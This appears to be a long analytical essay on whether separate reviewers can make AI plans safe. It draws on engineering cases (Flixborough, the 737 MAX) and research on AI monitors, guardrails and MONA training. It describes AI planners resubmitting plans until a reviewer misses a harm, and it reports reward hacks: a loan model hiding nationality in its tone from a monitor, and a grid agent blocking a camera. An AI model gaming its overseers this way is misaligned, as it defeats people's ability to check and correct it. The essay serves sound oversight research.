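Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined whether language models make the same mistakes, using three datasets with 349, 71 and 20 models. In two of the datasets, they took the test questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer. In the third, which involved résumés, they checked whether the models' scores were wrong in the same direction. Errors were substantially correlated in all three.

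Some of this overlap occurs because the models are related. Two Llama models from Meta, one of which builds on a relative of the other, gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Other cases are harder to explain. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. One developer may have used the other's model, or both may have trained on much the same data. A buyer who chose these two as independent reviewers could not have known from their names that they made nearly all the same mistakes on those questions.

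Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) report that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, strengthens this trend. Their analysis of the causes is preliminary, but they consider the trend a problem for using AI models to oversee other models.

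A better model still misses fewer problems, but other good models are more likely to miss the same ones. Leading developers train their models on overlapping text with similar methods, so they may fill the same gaps in their models' knowledge and leave the same ones unfilled.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with up to ten possible answers each, and every model got the same 160 questions wrong. If the models had picked their wrong answers at random, the paper calculates, about 23% of them would have chosen the most common wrong answer to a question. The actual share varied by question and was spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%.

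A newer test gives similar results on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

The best of the 15 models got 9.5% of the questions wrong, and on about a sixth of those, all 14 other models were wrong too. If each question had four possible answers, 14 models guessing at random would have included the right one about 98% of the time. The actual models included it on only about 83% of the questions the best model missed, because they share misconceptions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of all the questions, but the paper is too generous in describing the models as collectively knowing the answers.

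### From test questions to plans

Most of these figures measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula requires the rate at which both are wrong. Two people can give different wrong answers to a legal question, but if two reviewers overlook the lead in Washington's pipes, their reports will look the same on that point. Agreement on wrong answers is good evidence of a common cause, but it does not directly give the rate of joint misses or the covariance.

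Multiple-choice tests may also exaggerate the similarity between models' mistakes. Test writers design wrong options to be tempting, and when dozens of models agree on a "wrong" answer, the answer key is sometimes at fault. The tests may also understate the similarity, because a multiple-choice question shows the model the right answer, whereas a reviewer has to think of the hazard unprompted. In Iqbal's sensor test, which is closer to hazard review, all five models shared a blind spot for combined readings. Evidence from programming is more relevant than evidence from exam questions, since writing a program involves working out many cases that nobody has listed. But those programming problems have a definite right answer, and questions about a plan's effects on people and institutions often don't.

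How reviewers combine their judgements also matters. Majority voting is a poor way to find hazards, though it suits a flight computer, which has to produce one answer. One chemist who had read about lead dioxide would be outvoted by two who had not. If 60% of reviewers would miss a hazard, a panel of three that decides by majority will miss it about 65% of the time, and larger panels will miss it more often.

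If any reviewer can stop a plan, the panel misses a hazard only when everyone misses it, but it also raises more false alarms. If each of 15 reviewers independently rejected 5% of acceptable plans, the panel would reject 54% of them. Shared errors would reduce that figure, because reviewers would tend to object to the same harmless plans. A system could avoid some of these rejections by investigating when only one reviewer objects, as a HAZOP team does when it is unsure.

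Planner and reviewer can share errors too, which makes it less important for the planner to look for hazards as well. Suppose both use the same model, with the hard and easy hazards in the earlier example. If the planner tries to avoid hazards, most of those left in its plans will be hard ones, and the reviewer will miss about 81% of them. If the planner does not try, as under the proposal, the easy hazards remain too and the reviewer misses only 10% of the total. The reviewer looks much better in the second case, but 10% of all the hazards get through instead of 8.1%. Leaving foresight to the reviewer therefore lets through only slightly more hazards when the two have the same blind spots. If their errors were independent, it would let through ten times as many, because a careful planner would reduce the share that gets through from 10% to 1%.

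Reviewers are most likely to have different blind spots if they get their knowledge in different ways. For the Washington plan, a laboratory test on a length of old pipe would have added more to a water chemist's review than a second water chemist. The test could also have gone wrong, for example if the engineers had chosen an unusual piece of pipe, but a gap in the textbooks would not have affected it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, similarly recommend surrounding AI components with diverse backups and layers of simpler checks, ending in conventionally engineered software whose workings people understand. Such software is easiest to write for physical limits, such as a maximum pressure, and much harder to write for a plan whose harm depends on how people react.

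Developers can measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same faults. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes checking whether separately generated programs fail on the same inputs more often than chance predicts, and the same check would work for reviewers. A developer could give both reviewers 1,000 plans with known faults. If each missed 100 and their misses were independent, both would miss the same fault about 10 times. If they both missed the same 80, the second reviewer would have caught only 20 of the faults that the first had missed.

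This test would probably still overestimate the pair's performance. People can only include faults they know about, so the test plans would contain few of the hazards that nobody has thought of, for which θ is close to 1.

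## Whether an AI plan can be reviewed like an engineering design

Reviewers with different blind spots still need something definite to review. Step 3 of the argument is that they can examine an AI plan as they would a design. A HAZOP team can examine a design this way because the team has the design intent, full drawings, separate nodes to study and parts that fail in familiar ways. It also expects the company to build what is on the drawings and not change it afterwards.

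AI plans differ in how many of these features they have. Suppose an AI writes three plans: a *data migration* that moves a hospital's patient records to a new database, a *factory schedule* that assigns a week's jobs to machines and crews, and a *public-information campaign* to persuade a city's residents to test their taps for lead.

| What a reviewer needs | Data migration | Factory schedule | Public-information campaign |
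|---|---|---|---|
| A stated intent | Every record arrives once, unchanged | Orders finish on time, but single slots may have no purpose of their own | Clear for the campaign, vague for each message |
| A complete description | The script contains every command | Jobs, machines and times, but not how crews really work | Every word of the leaflet, but not what readers will do |
| Parts to examine one at a time | Mostly | Only loosely, since one delay moves other jobs | Hardly, since people see the messages together |
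| Known ways of failing | Lost, duplicated or garbled records | Breakdowns, late materials, absent staff | Some precedents, but no reliable list |
| No change after review | Easy to enforce | Unrealistic for a whole week | Unrealistic once the public reacts |

The migration is in some ways easier to review than a chemical plant, because the computer will run exactly the commands in the script. The campaign is much harder to review. Step 3 is probably true of the migration, partly true of the schedule and doubtful for the campaign, but it looks like one claim because all three are called "plans".

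### What the reviewer has to work with

A short program can check whether a database migration did what was intended by comparing the old and new databases. A job schedule is harder to check. The AI may have put job 17 on machine 4 at three in the morning only because that arrangement got the best overall score. If someone asks for the purpose of that slot, the AI can write one, but the purpose it gives may have had nothing to do with the choice.

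One response is to withhold the planner's stated purpose from the reviewer. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested AI reviewers of agents that operate ordinary desktop software. Each reviewer saw the user's original instruction, the current screen and the proposed next action, but not the agent's purpose for that action. This protects the reviewer from a misleading explanation, but it also removes information that a HAZOP team relies on. A reviewer who sees the step "stop the nightly backup" needs to know why the planner proposed it and how long the backup would be stopped. It would probably be better to show the reviewer the planner's purpose too, as a claim to check against the user's instruction.

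Even a complete script gives the reviewer only part of the information needed. It lists the operations but not the data, and an old hospital database may contain allergies that a clerk typed into the address field. The plan for the campaign leaves out even more, because the effects depend on how many people panic, how many samples the laboratories can handle, and how a local radio presenter interprets it. Engineering drawings are also incomplete, as those of Washington's treatment works would have been, so the difference is one of degree.

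Nuclear safety offers a useful way to judge how far an AI plan can be reviewed like an engineering design. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) argues that engineers can test an AI component for its intended use if they limit what goes into it and what it can affect. A hospital database migration that runs on a copy meets this condition until the hospital switches to the new database. A city's leaflet campaign can't meet it, though the city could try the leaflet in one district first.

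### Steps that look safe one at a time

Dividing a plan into steps is easy, but a step may be safe only because of another step. Deleting an old database is harmless if the previous step was to compare the contents of every record, but disastrous if it was only to count them. In the factory, a manager could reasonably postpone maintenance or put a tired crew on overtime, but doing both in the same week might cause an accident.

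Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's results show that a reviewer can judge most single steps correctly and still do poorly on tasks that contain a hazard. The best reviewer, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly classified 79.9% of 324 proposed actions as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. It was right about every action from ordinary tasks, but only half of the 58 actions from tasks in which the researchers had planted a hazard. In one such task, the user asked the agent to clear only YouTube's browsing history, and the agent should have kept the rest.

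An agent then carried out 45 of these tasks with and without the reviewer. It finished 17 tasks unsafely without the reviewer and 15 with it. The reviewer made one unsafe run safe, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped a run that had been safe without it.

A change of two tasks in 45 could easily be due to chance, and developers have released stronger models since. The test also doesn't show that dividing the task into steps caused the poor result, because the reviewer also did badly on single actions from the same tasks. But anyone who had seen only the 79.9% figure would have expected a much larger improvement. Reviewers of AI plans therefore need to be tested on whole plans with hidden hazards.

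### A temporary pipe at Flixborough

The Flixborough disaster of 1974 shows how readily competent people change a design after review, even though leaving it alone sounds like the easiest condition to meet.

The Department of Employment's *The Flixborough disaster* (1975), the report of the official inquiry, describes a plant that passed hot cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors under pressure. On the evening of 27 March 1974, staff found a leak in the fifth reactor, and the next morning they found a crack about six feet long. At a meeting, managers decided to remove the reactor, join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe, and restart. According to the inquiry, everyone at the meeting seems to have considered the pipe a routine plumbing job.

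The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20 inches. Each reactor stood 14 inches lower than the one before, so the pipe also needed a bend. The only drawing of it was in chalk on the workshop floor. The engineers checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would withstand the pressure. They did not calculate the forces on a bent pipe between two flexible joints, where the pressure produced a thrust of about 38 tonnes and tended to twist the assembly. The manufacturer of the joints had warned against such an arrangement in its guide for designers, but nobody consulted it.

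The company's works engineer had left, and it had not yet replaced him. One of the remaining engineers sketched proper supports for the pipe, but nobody built them and he did not insist.

The staff tested the pipe for leaks at up to 9 kilograms per square centimetre, although the plant's safety valves would not open until the pressure reached 11. The British Standard called for a strength test at a pressure above that. The inquiry concluded that such a test would almost certainly have broken the pipe and prevented the disaster.

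The plant was running again by 1 April. The pipe caused no trouble for two months, although one witness noticed that it seemed to lift slightly off its supports under pressure. On 1 June, during a restart after other repairs, it failed and released a cloud of vapour. The cloud exploded, killing 28 people, 18 of them in the control room. Some experts argued that a smaller pipe had failed first, but the inquiry found that this would have required a long series of unlikely events.

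Washington's engineers lacked knowledge about lead in old pipes, but there was no similar gap in knowledge here. The inquiry called the design of the connection "in essence a simple engineering problem", and almost any review by a qualified mechanical engineer would probably have caught the flaw. The plant's original design was good, but reviewing it could not protect a plant that now contained something not in that design.

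An earlier improvisation had caused the crack. Staff had used cooling water to dilute small cyclohexane leaks, and nitrates in the water had corroded the steel. Spraying water on a leak must have seemed even less like a design change than fitting a pipe did.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had far more formal review than the Flixborough works, but people who needed to know about a change to its MCAS software still didn't learn of it. MCAS could push the aeroplane's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing designed it to counter the MAX's tendency to pitch up, which came from the position of its engines, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. In October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS and two aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

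The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and judged the result "catastrophic". On 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved a redesign that let MCAS also act at lower speeds. Just over three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

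The official had therefore approved the omission based on an out-of-date account of the system. This can happen without anyone lying if the approval and the change go through an organisation separately.

The other fault was an assumption about how quickly pilots would react. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to such a failure within about four seconds, which Boeing recorded as the typical reaction time. From 2015 onwards, Boeing's record also included the test result of ten seconds, a reaction time classed as catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing updated this record six times without sharing the test result with the FAA, though no specific FAA rule required Boeing to share it.

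The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) urged the FAA to act while both crashes were still under investigation. The NTSB was concerned that the pilots had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. It also noted that the FAA let manufacturers make such assumptions without clear guidance on how to account for several alarms at once.

The committee's report was written by its Democratic staff and is openly hostile to Boeing, but its dates and reaction times come from Boeing's own documents. They suggest that a reviewer of any plan that depends on people should list what the plan assumes those people will do, and ask what happens if they do it late or not at all. Nearly every line of the plan for the campaign to test taps makes such an assumption.

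### Agents that revise the plan as they go

Boeing's managers at least approved their redesign at a recorded time, whereas many AI agents have no fixed plan to change. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement in which the agent writes down its next step, carries it out, reads the result, and only then decides on the following step. A reviewer at the start would have little more than an outline to review.

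Suppose the hospital's new database rejects 2,000 records because they have no date of birth. The agent fills in 1 January 1900. The records load, the totals match and the migration finishes on time. Months later, a program that checks drug doses treats a child as over 120 years old. Like the 20-inch pipe, the false date solves the immediate problem with whatever is available, and nothing seems wrong for a while.

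Engineers deal with such cases through *management of change*, which requires people to review a modification before it takes effect. The Department of Employment inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain modifications to the same standards as the original plant. It also recommended that, after a significant modification to any pressurised system containing hazardous materials, a competent person inspect and test the system before it returned to service.

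For an AI agent, the equivalent would be to store the approved plan, have separate software compare each action with it, and send any departure back to the reviewer. The reviewer should compare each revised plan with the one it originally approved, not only with the last version, because small changes can add up to a large one.

Someone still has to decide what counts as a change, and people got this wrong in the engineering cases. The managers at Flixborough saw their modification as plumbing. In Miami, FIGG argued that retightening the rods was not a design change. Software could apply a strict rule to the migration, such as treating any command not in the script as a change. Nobody could write such a simple rule for the campaign, because even a small edit to a leaflet, such as replacing "may be unsafe" with "is unsafe", could change how a whole city behaves.

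#### What it costs

Management of change takes time. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, points out that if a company finds problems with its chosen option and picks another, the procedure starts again and delays the work. AI agents would face this problem constantly. If an agent departs from its plan in 20 of 200 steps, and a person needs an hour to review each departure, the task takes 20 extra hours. An AI reviewer might need only seconds, but if it wrongly rejects 5% of acceptable changes and its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of rejecting at least one of 20 acceptable changes (1 − 0.95²⁰).

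People are also tempted to avoid the procedure when it causes delay. The managers at Flixborough wanted to resume production quickly, and the inquiry blamed this for much of what they overlooked, although it did not think they had knowingly taken a risk. Stopping can also be dangerous. A hospital with half its records in each database may be worse off than one with a few false dates, so the original plan should include points at which the agent can safely stop and wait.

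Reviewers can avoid some repeat reviews by approving certain changes in advance. They might allow the migration agent to set aside up to 50 faulty records and continue, but require it to stop if there are more. The factory could let its agent move jobs between identical machines but not postpone maintenance. The city might approve a budget and a list of factual claims for the campaign, and require review of any new claim.

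Approving changes in advance moves decisions to a time when people can think about them. Bye expects AI to be easier for humans to oversee when it works away from a plant's live controls, because engineers have more time to analyse the implications. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary from Britain's safety regulator, notes that the explosion came during start-up, when staff were making critical decisions under stress. But advance approval works only for situations that somebody foresaw. If the reviewers had never thought of missing dates of birth, the agent would still have to stop and ask.

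### Resubmitting until something passes

Even a plan that stays fixed after approval may differ from a design in how it was approved. Engineers normally choose a design because they expect it to work, then submit it for review. An AI planner can revise and resubmit a rejected plan until a version passes, which makes the final version partly a product of the reviewer's mistakes.

Suppose every version that the planner submits is harmful, and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of passing each one. After 14 attempts, the chance that at least one harmful plan has passed is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%, even though the reviewer is as accurate on the fourteenth plan as on the first.

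The planner could do better than this if it learned from rejections. If each rejection raised the next version's chance of approval by one percentage point, from 5% to 6% and so on, the planner would need only eight attempts to have a better than even chance of getting a version approved.

The calculation assumes that every version is harmful, but most planners would presumably write some acceptable ones. Suppose the reviewer also passes 95% of acceptable plans, and that each new version is drawn independently from the same mix of acceptable and harmful plans.

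| Share of versions that are harmful | Chance of approving a harmful plan if the planner has one attempt | Chance if it resubmits until one passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 32% |
| 100% | 5% | 100% |

For an ordinary task, resubmitting a rejected plan does hardly any damage, because the reviewer will usually approve an acceptable version before it mistakenly approves a harmful one. Resubmission is dangerous when nearly every workable plan does harm, as when scheduling work at a factory where crews can meet the deadline only by skipping maintenance.

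The assumption of independence can also overstate the risk. If the planner keeps submitting the same hazard in different words, a reviewer that recognised it once will probably recognise it again. The 51% figure applies better to a planner that tries a different hazard each time until the reviewer misses one. Such a planner may also find wording that a human reader likes, regardless of what the plan would do.

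Engineers also sometimes describe a design in a way meant to influence its review. In 2013, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, they agreed to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and the Boeing employee who did certification work on the FAA's behalf accepted the plan. Boeing replied that the team had decided to keep the name MCAS, and the committee acknowledges that some documents sent to the FAA did call the function new. Still, the employees were choosing a description partly for its effect on the review. The main difference for AI is how quickly it can try again. An AI planner could write 14 versions in an hour, while a redesign takes an engineering company months of work.

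### Explaining faults, limiting attempts and reviewing afresh

A reviewer could explain what is wrong with a rejected plan so that the planner can fix the fault without guessing. Sun and colleagues built a reviewer that can let a step proceed, refuse it, or send it back with reasons. The agent revises a returned step and the reviewer checks it again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Most of the tests involved harmful requests or malicious instructions hidden in a legitimate task. Averaged over four agents, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 74.45% to 10.42%, and the share of legitimate tasks that the agents completed rose from 28.45% to 68.60%.

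Explanations may also help bad plans pass review. Sun and colleagues put an older reviewer, trained to rate each step as safe or unsafe, into the same system. On one set of tests, the agents completed far fewer legitimate tasks with the older reviewer, but fewer attacks succeeded in six of the eight comparisons. With GPT-5.1 as the agent and the malicious instruction in the user's own request, 8.41% of attacks succeeded under the older reviewer and 17.40% under the one that gave fuller reasons. The two reviewers had different training, and the older one may have been stricter, so this doesn't prove that the explanations caused the difference. It does show that a system can complete more legitimate tasks while stopping fewer attacks.

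The content of a reviewer's explanation for rejecting a plan probably matters. A reviewer who writes "This step deletes records that nobody has copied" gives the planner information about the hospital's records. If the reviewer instead writes "I reject any plan containing the word *delete*", the planner learns only the reviewer's rule and could satisfy it by writing "clear" instead.

A limit on attempts is simpler. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan allowed an agent three proposals at each point in a task, and ended the run if the reviewer rejected all three. If the reviewer has a 5% chance of approving each harmful version, the chance that at least one of three passes is about 14%. The limit has to apply to the whole task, because a long task may contain many such points, and otherwise a user can start again in a new session. When the attempts run out, a person should consider whether the task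 has an acceptable plan.

Limits of this kind don't help if the developer has already trained the planner by rewarding it whenever the reviewer approved. Training may involve many thousands of attempts, and the planner would apply what it learned from them to its first submission. The developer should keep at least one reviewer out of training.

That reviewer could then examine the final version from scratch. If it had an independent 5% chance of missing the harm, the 51% chance of a miss after 14 attempts would fall to about 2.6%. If it were another copy of the first reviewer and missed 81% of what the first had missed, as in the earlier example with hard hazards, the chance would fall only to about 41%.

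The fresh reviewer should judge the plan before seeing the earlier comments, which would draw its attention to faults the planner has already fixed. But whoever gives the final approval should know how many versions came before. If the reviewer has rejected 13 plans for the same task, harmful plans are probably common for that task, and the fourteenth deserves more suspicion than a plan that passed the first time.

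## Whether separate review removes the need to predict consequences or moves it

Step 4 of the argument is that a planner need not predict what its plan will do, because a reviewer will do that afterwards. Engineering designers do make such predictions. Whoever designs the refuelling operation has to predict that 500 litres a minute will fill a 10,000-litre tank in 20 minutes, that the hose can withstand the pump's pressure, and that air can leave the tank as fast as fuel enters it.

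HAZOP depends on the designers' predictions. A team can discuss "more flow" or "high temperature" only if a designer has already worked out what the flow and temperature should be. The analysts then predict what will happen if a valve sticks or a step comes late. Engineering therefore divides prediction between the two groups, and the designers must still do their share. At Flixborough, the engineers skipped a designer's calculation, the thrust on a bent pipe, and nobody else did it.

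The strong version of step 4, in which the planner predicts nothing, has no precedent in these methods. In a weaker version, the planner would predict whether its plan will achieve its purpose and leave the side effects to the reviewer. Engineers do something close to this, and it works best when predicting the side effects requires different knowledge from predicting whether the plan will achieve its purpose. For example, an engineer could know that chloramine forms fewer harmful by-products than chlorine without knowing anything about the scale inside old lead pipes.

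When a plan depends on people, the knowledge needed to predict whether it will work can often also be used to steer them. To estimate whether a leaflet will get residents to test their taps, a planner needs some model of how people respond to a warning, and it could use the same model to frighten them. A planner without that knowledge could not easily steer people, which was part of the proposal's appeal, but it also could not write a good leaflet except by copying one that had worked before.

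### The tool AI debate

The best-known argument for an AI that plans without acting comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2012 he criticised the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting this kind of AI, which he called *tool AI*. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique. His example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, displays the best one, and leaves the driver free to ignore it.

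According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ in only one instruction. Both calculate which action would score best on some measure, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool reports it, along with the intermediate outcomes it would probably cause and other actions that scored well.

In an exchange with the investor Jaan Tallinn, he wrote the tool out as a short program. For every possible action, a prediction function estimates the outcome and a utility function scores it. The program then reports the action with the highest score.

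Tool AI separates planning from acting, whereas the proposal for reviewing AI plans separates planning from predicting. Karnofsky's tool does all the predicting. The person who reads its report can reject the plan but has no independent forecast to judge it by, because the plan and the forecast come from the same source. His argument may be a good one for keeping people in charge of the final step, but it doesn't support step 4.

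Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, quotes the short program in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* and objects that it leaves four hard parts unexplained: a component that infers what the user wants, a world model that predicts consequences, a search that finds good plans without trying every one, and a way of explaining the result. Somebody would still have to build all four for an AI that only makes suggestions. According to a commenter on the reposted critique, Tallinn similarly thought the prediction function was too convenient a place to hide the details.

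For a planner without foresight, the search is the most important part. Yudkowsky points out that route-finding software doesn't check every route. A standard method, A* search, estimates how far each partial route still has to go and extends the promising ones. The estimate is a rough prediction, and without it the search would waste most of its time on routes that don't lead to the destination.

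The waste grows quickly with the length of the plan. A plan with ten steps and five options at each step has about 9.8 million possible versions. A planner with no foresight would have to pass all of them to the reviewer, who would need 113 days to check them at one per second. If the planner could foresee enough to rule out three of the five options at each step, only 1,024 versions would be left to review.

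Yudkowsky concludes more broadly that making a tool AI safe would take nearly the same specialists as making an agent safe. One can doubt that and still accept his list of four parts. Another commenter defends Karnofsky by saying that he claimed tool AI would be safer, not easier to build. That seems a fair reading, but it doesn't remove any of the parts from the list.

### Plans chosen for their effect on the reader

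The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong raises a different problem in *Tools versus agents*. The most efficient plan for a large task would probably be a long list of commands to type, laboratories to fund and emails to send. Few readers could tell what it would lead to, so they would have to judge the plan by the AI's summary. Armstrong concludes that writing a good summary is nearly the whole problem. If the AI rates its summaries by how people react to them, it may rank a terrible plan first because the summary is appealing.

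Commenters on the post argued about when this would happen, and much of their disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the AI scores. Suppose a city asks for a plan for a bridge. Plan A has a 90% chance of producing a sound bridge if the council adopts it, but only a 20% chance of being adopted because it looks expensive. Plan B has a 60% chance of producing a sound bridge if adopted, and a cheerful summary raises its chance of adoption to 90%.

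An AI that scores each plan as if someone had carried it out scores A higher, at 90% to B's 60%. An AI that scores what will happen after it shows the plan to the council scores B higher, at 54% to A's 18%. Armstrong's warning applies mainly to the second AI. One advantage of the second method is that it drops plans nobody would accept. A developer could adopt it unintentionally by training an AI on whether its users' projects turned out well.

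A planner with no model of the council could not calculate the chances of adoption, so it could not choose B on that basis. This is the best argument for not giving a planner such a model. The argument does not apply to a planner that has learned from thousands of approvals which wording tends to pass, because that planner can favour cheerful summaries without predicting anything about councils.

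### Proposers and critics

The engineer Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposes something much closer to hazard analysis in *The Open Agency Model*. In his "open agency", some AI models propose plans, and a varied set of critics helps select among them. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and deadlines, while monitors check the results and guide revisions. Drexler has in mind tasks such as building a factory or developing a drug, which already involve many people with separate roles.

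Drexler separates the roles so that no single system sets the goal, writes the plan, approves it and carries it out, but he does not keep the planner ignorant. He writes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence" and that large, arbitrarily capable models could fill any or all of the roles. He also expects better world models to lead to better plans.

He notes that an open agency would discard most of the plans it generated, which is harmless if writing and reviewing plans takes few resources. His planners can also foresee a good deal, which gives the critics several reasonable plans to compare. Without that foresight, the critics would have the same roles but much worse plans to review.

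### A separate predictor

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the reviewer a world model. The reviewer, a "Scientist AI", explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Its world model generates causal theories that could explain the available data and assigns each a probability. An "inference machine" then estimates the probability that a possible answer to a question is right.

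The inference machine is supposed to weigh all the plausible theories instead of relying on the most likely one. Suppose a hospital plans to switch databases at midnight. One theory, with a probability of 80%, is that everyone will stop using the old database on time, in which case the chance of harm is 1%. Another, with a probability of 20%, is that some night staff will keep entering prescriptions in the old one, in which case the chance of harm is 40%. The combined chance of harm is 8.8% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40%). A guardrail that blocked any plan with a chance of harm above 5% would stop the switch, but it would allow the switch if it considered only the more likely theory.

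Separate review adds a second system that predicts consequences, but the planner still predicts them too. Bengio and colleagues worry about AI agents that foresee too much, and they say the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards. In the short term, they would build the guardrail by fine-tuning an existing frontier model, which could well share blind spots with planners built on similar models.

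Bengio and colleagues are also wary of asking the predictor to plan, so they keep it from doing so. Choosing plans for their high chance of success resembles maximising a reward, and a goal that is hard to reach safely may push the system towards loopholes in its safety rules. The proposal examined here instead restricts the planner, which is kept from predicting consequences.

A prediction can also change what it predicts. If a reviewer announced that the leaflet about taps would send thousands of residents to hospital for blood tests, the announcement itself might send them there. Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the Scientist AI what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. A second copy could then judge whether showing people the answer would do harm. A hazard analyst studying a pump doesn't have this problem, because the pump behaves the same whatever the analyst predicts.

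### A world model that others can check

Of these designs, guaranteed safe AI comes closest to allowing a planner without foresight. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's output would affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or at least a limit on the probability of harm. The planner could work in any way, even by choosing its steps at random, provided the verifier could show that the chosen plan met the specification.

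Somebody still has to build the world model, and it has to cover every effect that the specification mentions. Engineers have written such models by hand for some aircraft controllers, because they know how aircraft behave and where they will fly. People are much harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both understandable and highly accurate, and say such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. If they are right, the reviewer would need something close to human-level AI even if the planner for the tap-testing campaign were very simple.

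They offer a way to review plans with less prediction, though the plans may take longer. The world model can list everything people might do, and the verifier can require the plan to be safe in every case. Suppose a city has 100,000 homes and a laboratory that can test 2,000 water samples a week, and nobody knows how many residents will send one in. A plan to post leaflets to 2,000 homes a week is safe whatever residents do, as long as each home sends at most one sample, but it takes 50 weeks. If the city could predict that one home in ten would respond, it could post 20,000 leaflets a week and finish in five weeks.

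A proof that a plan is safe in a world model guarantees safety in reality only if the model is accurate. If the model has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong at each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe over 200 steps has at least an 82% chance of being safe in reality (0.999²⁰⁰), which would be a poor guarantee for a chemical plant.

Some object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a dangerous AI would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI can exist, so can a sufficiently accurate world model. This reply shows that an accurate model could exist inside a capable AI, but not that people could extract it, check it and give it to a reviewer.

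*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes keeping the model inside the agent but having the agent learn it in a form that can be formally analyzed. A reviewer could then check the planner's predictions instead of making a full set from scratch. But both the planner and the reviewer would miss anything the model omits.

### Training a planner to leave foresight to its overseer

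Another approach changes how developers train the planner. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent gets credit for an action based on all the rewards that follow, so it learns long sequences of steps that end in a high score. Some of these sequences are *reward hacks*, which score well without doing what the developers wanted. A hack spread over several steps can be very hard for people to recognise.

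Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, give the agent credit only for its next step. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each point, training favours the action with the highest value of

r<sub>I</sub> + r<sub>A</sub>,

where r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>A</sub> is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer gives this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose every step looks useful to the overseer.

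In one experiment, a language model reviewed invented loan applications. It rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers rigged the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow indicated it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

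With ordinary training, the model learned to convey an applicant's nationality through tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used the tone to decide. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

#### How much the overseer has to foresee

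A toy experiment shows how an agent's foresight and its overseer's can substitute for each other. An agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole, and the task would end when a camera detected the box there. The agent could get more reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead training let the agent plan, and added random errors to the overseer's approval.

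When approval was good, an agent that planned only one step ahead behaved as intended. As errors in the approval grew, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, and agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers could find a planning distance that avoided both poor performance and camera blocking. The experiment used a very small world with two boxes, so the exact results won't carry over to real plans, but it is the most direct evidence here that removing a planner's foresight puts more demands on whoever approves its work.

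MONA also requires the overseer's foresight to come from judging whether a step seems sensible, not from seeing whether it worked. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with a trial run, in which a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision and the success of that decision determined the approval. The smuggling came back, because a summary that hinted at nationality led to better decisions.

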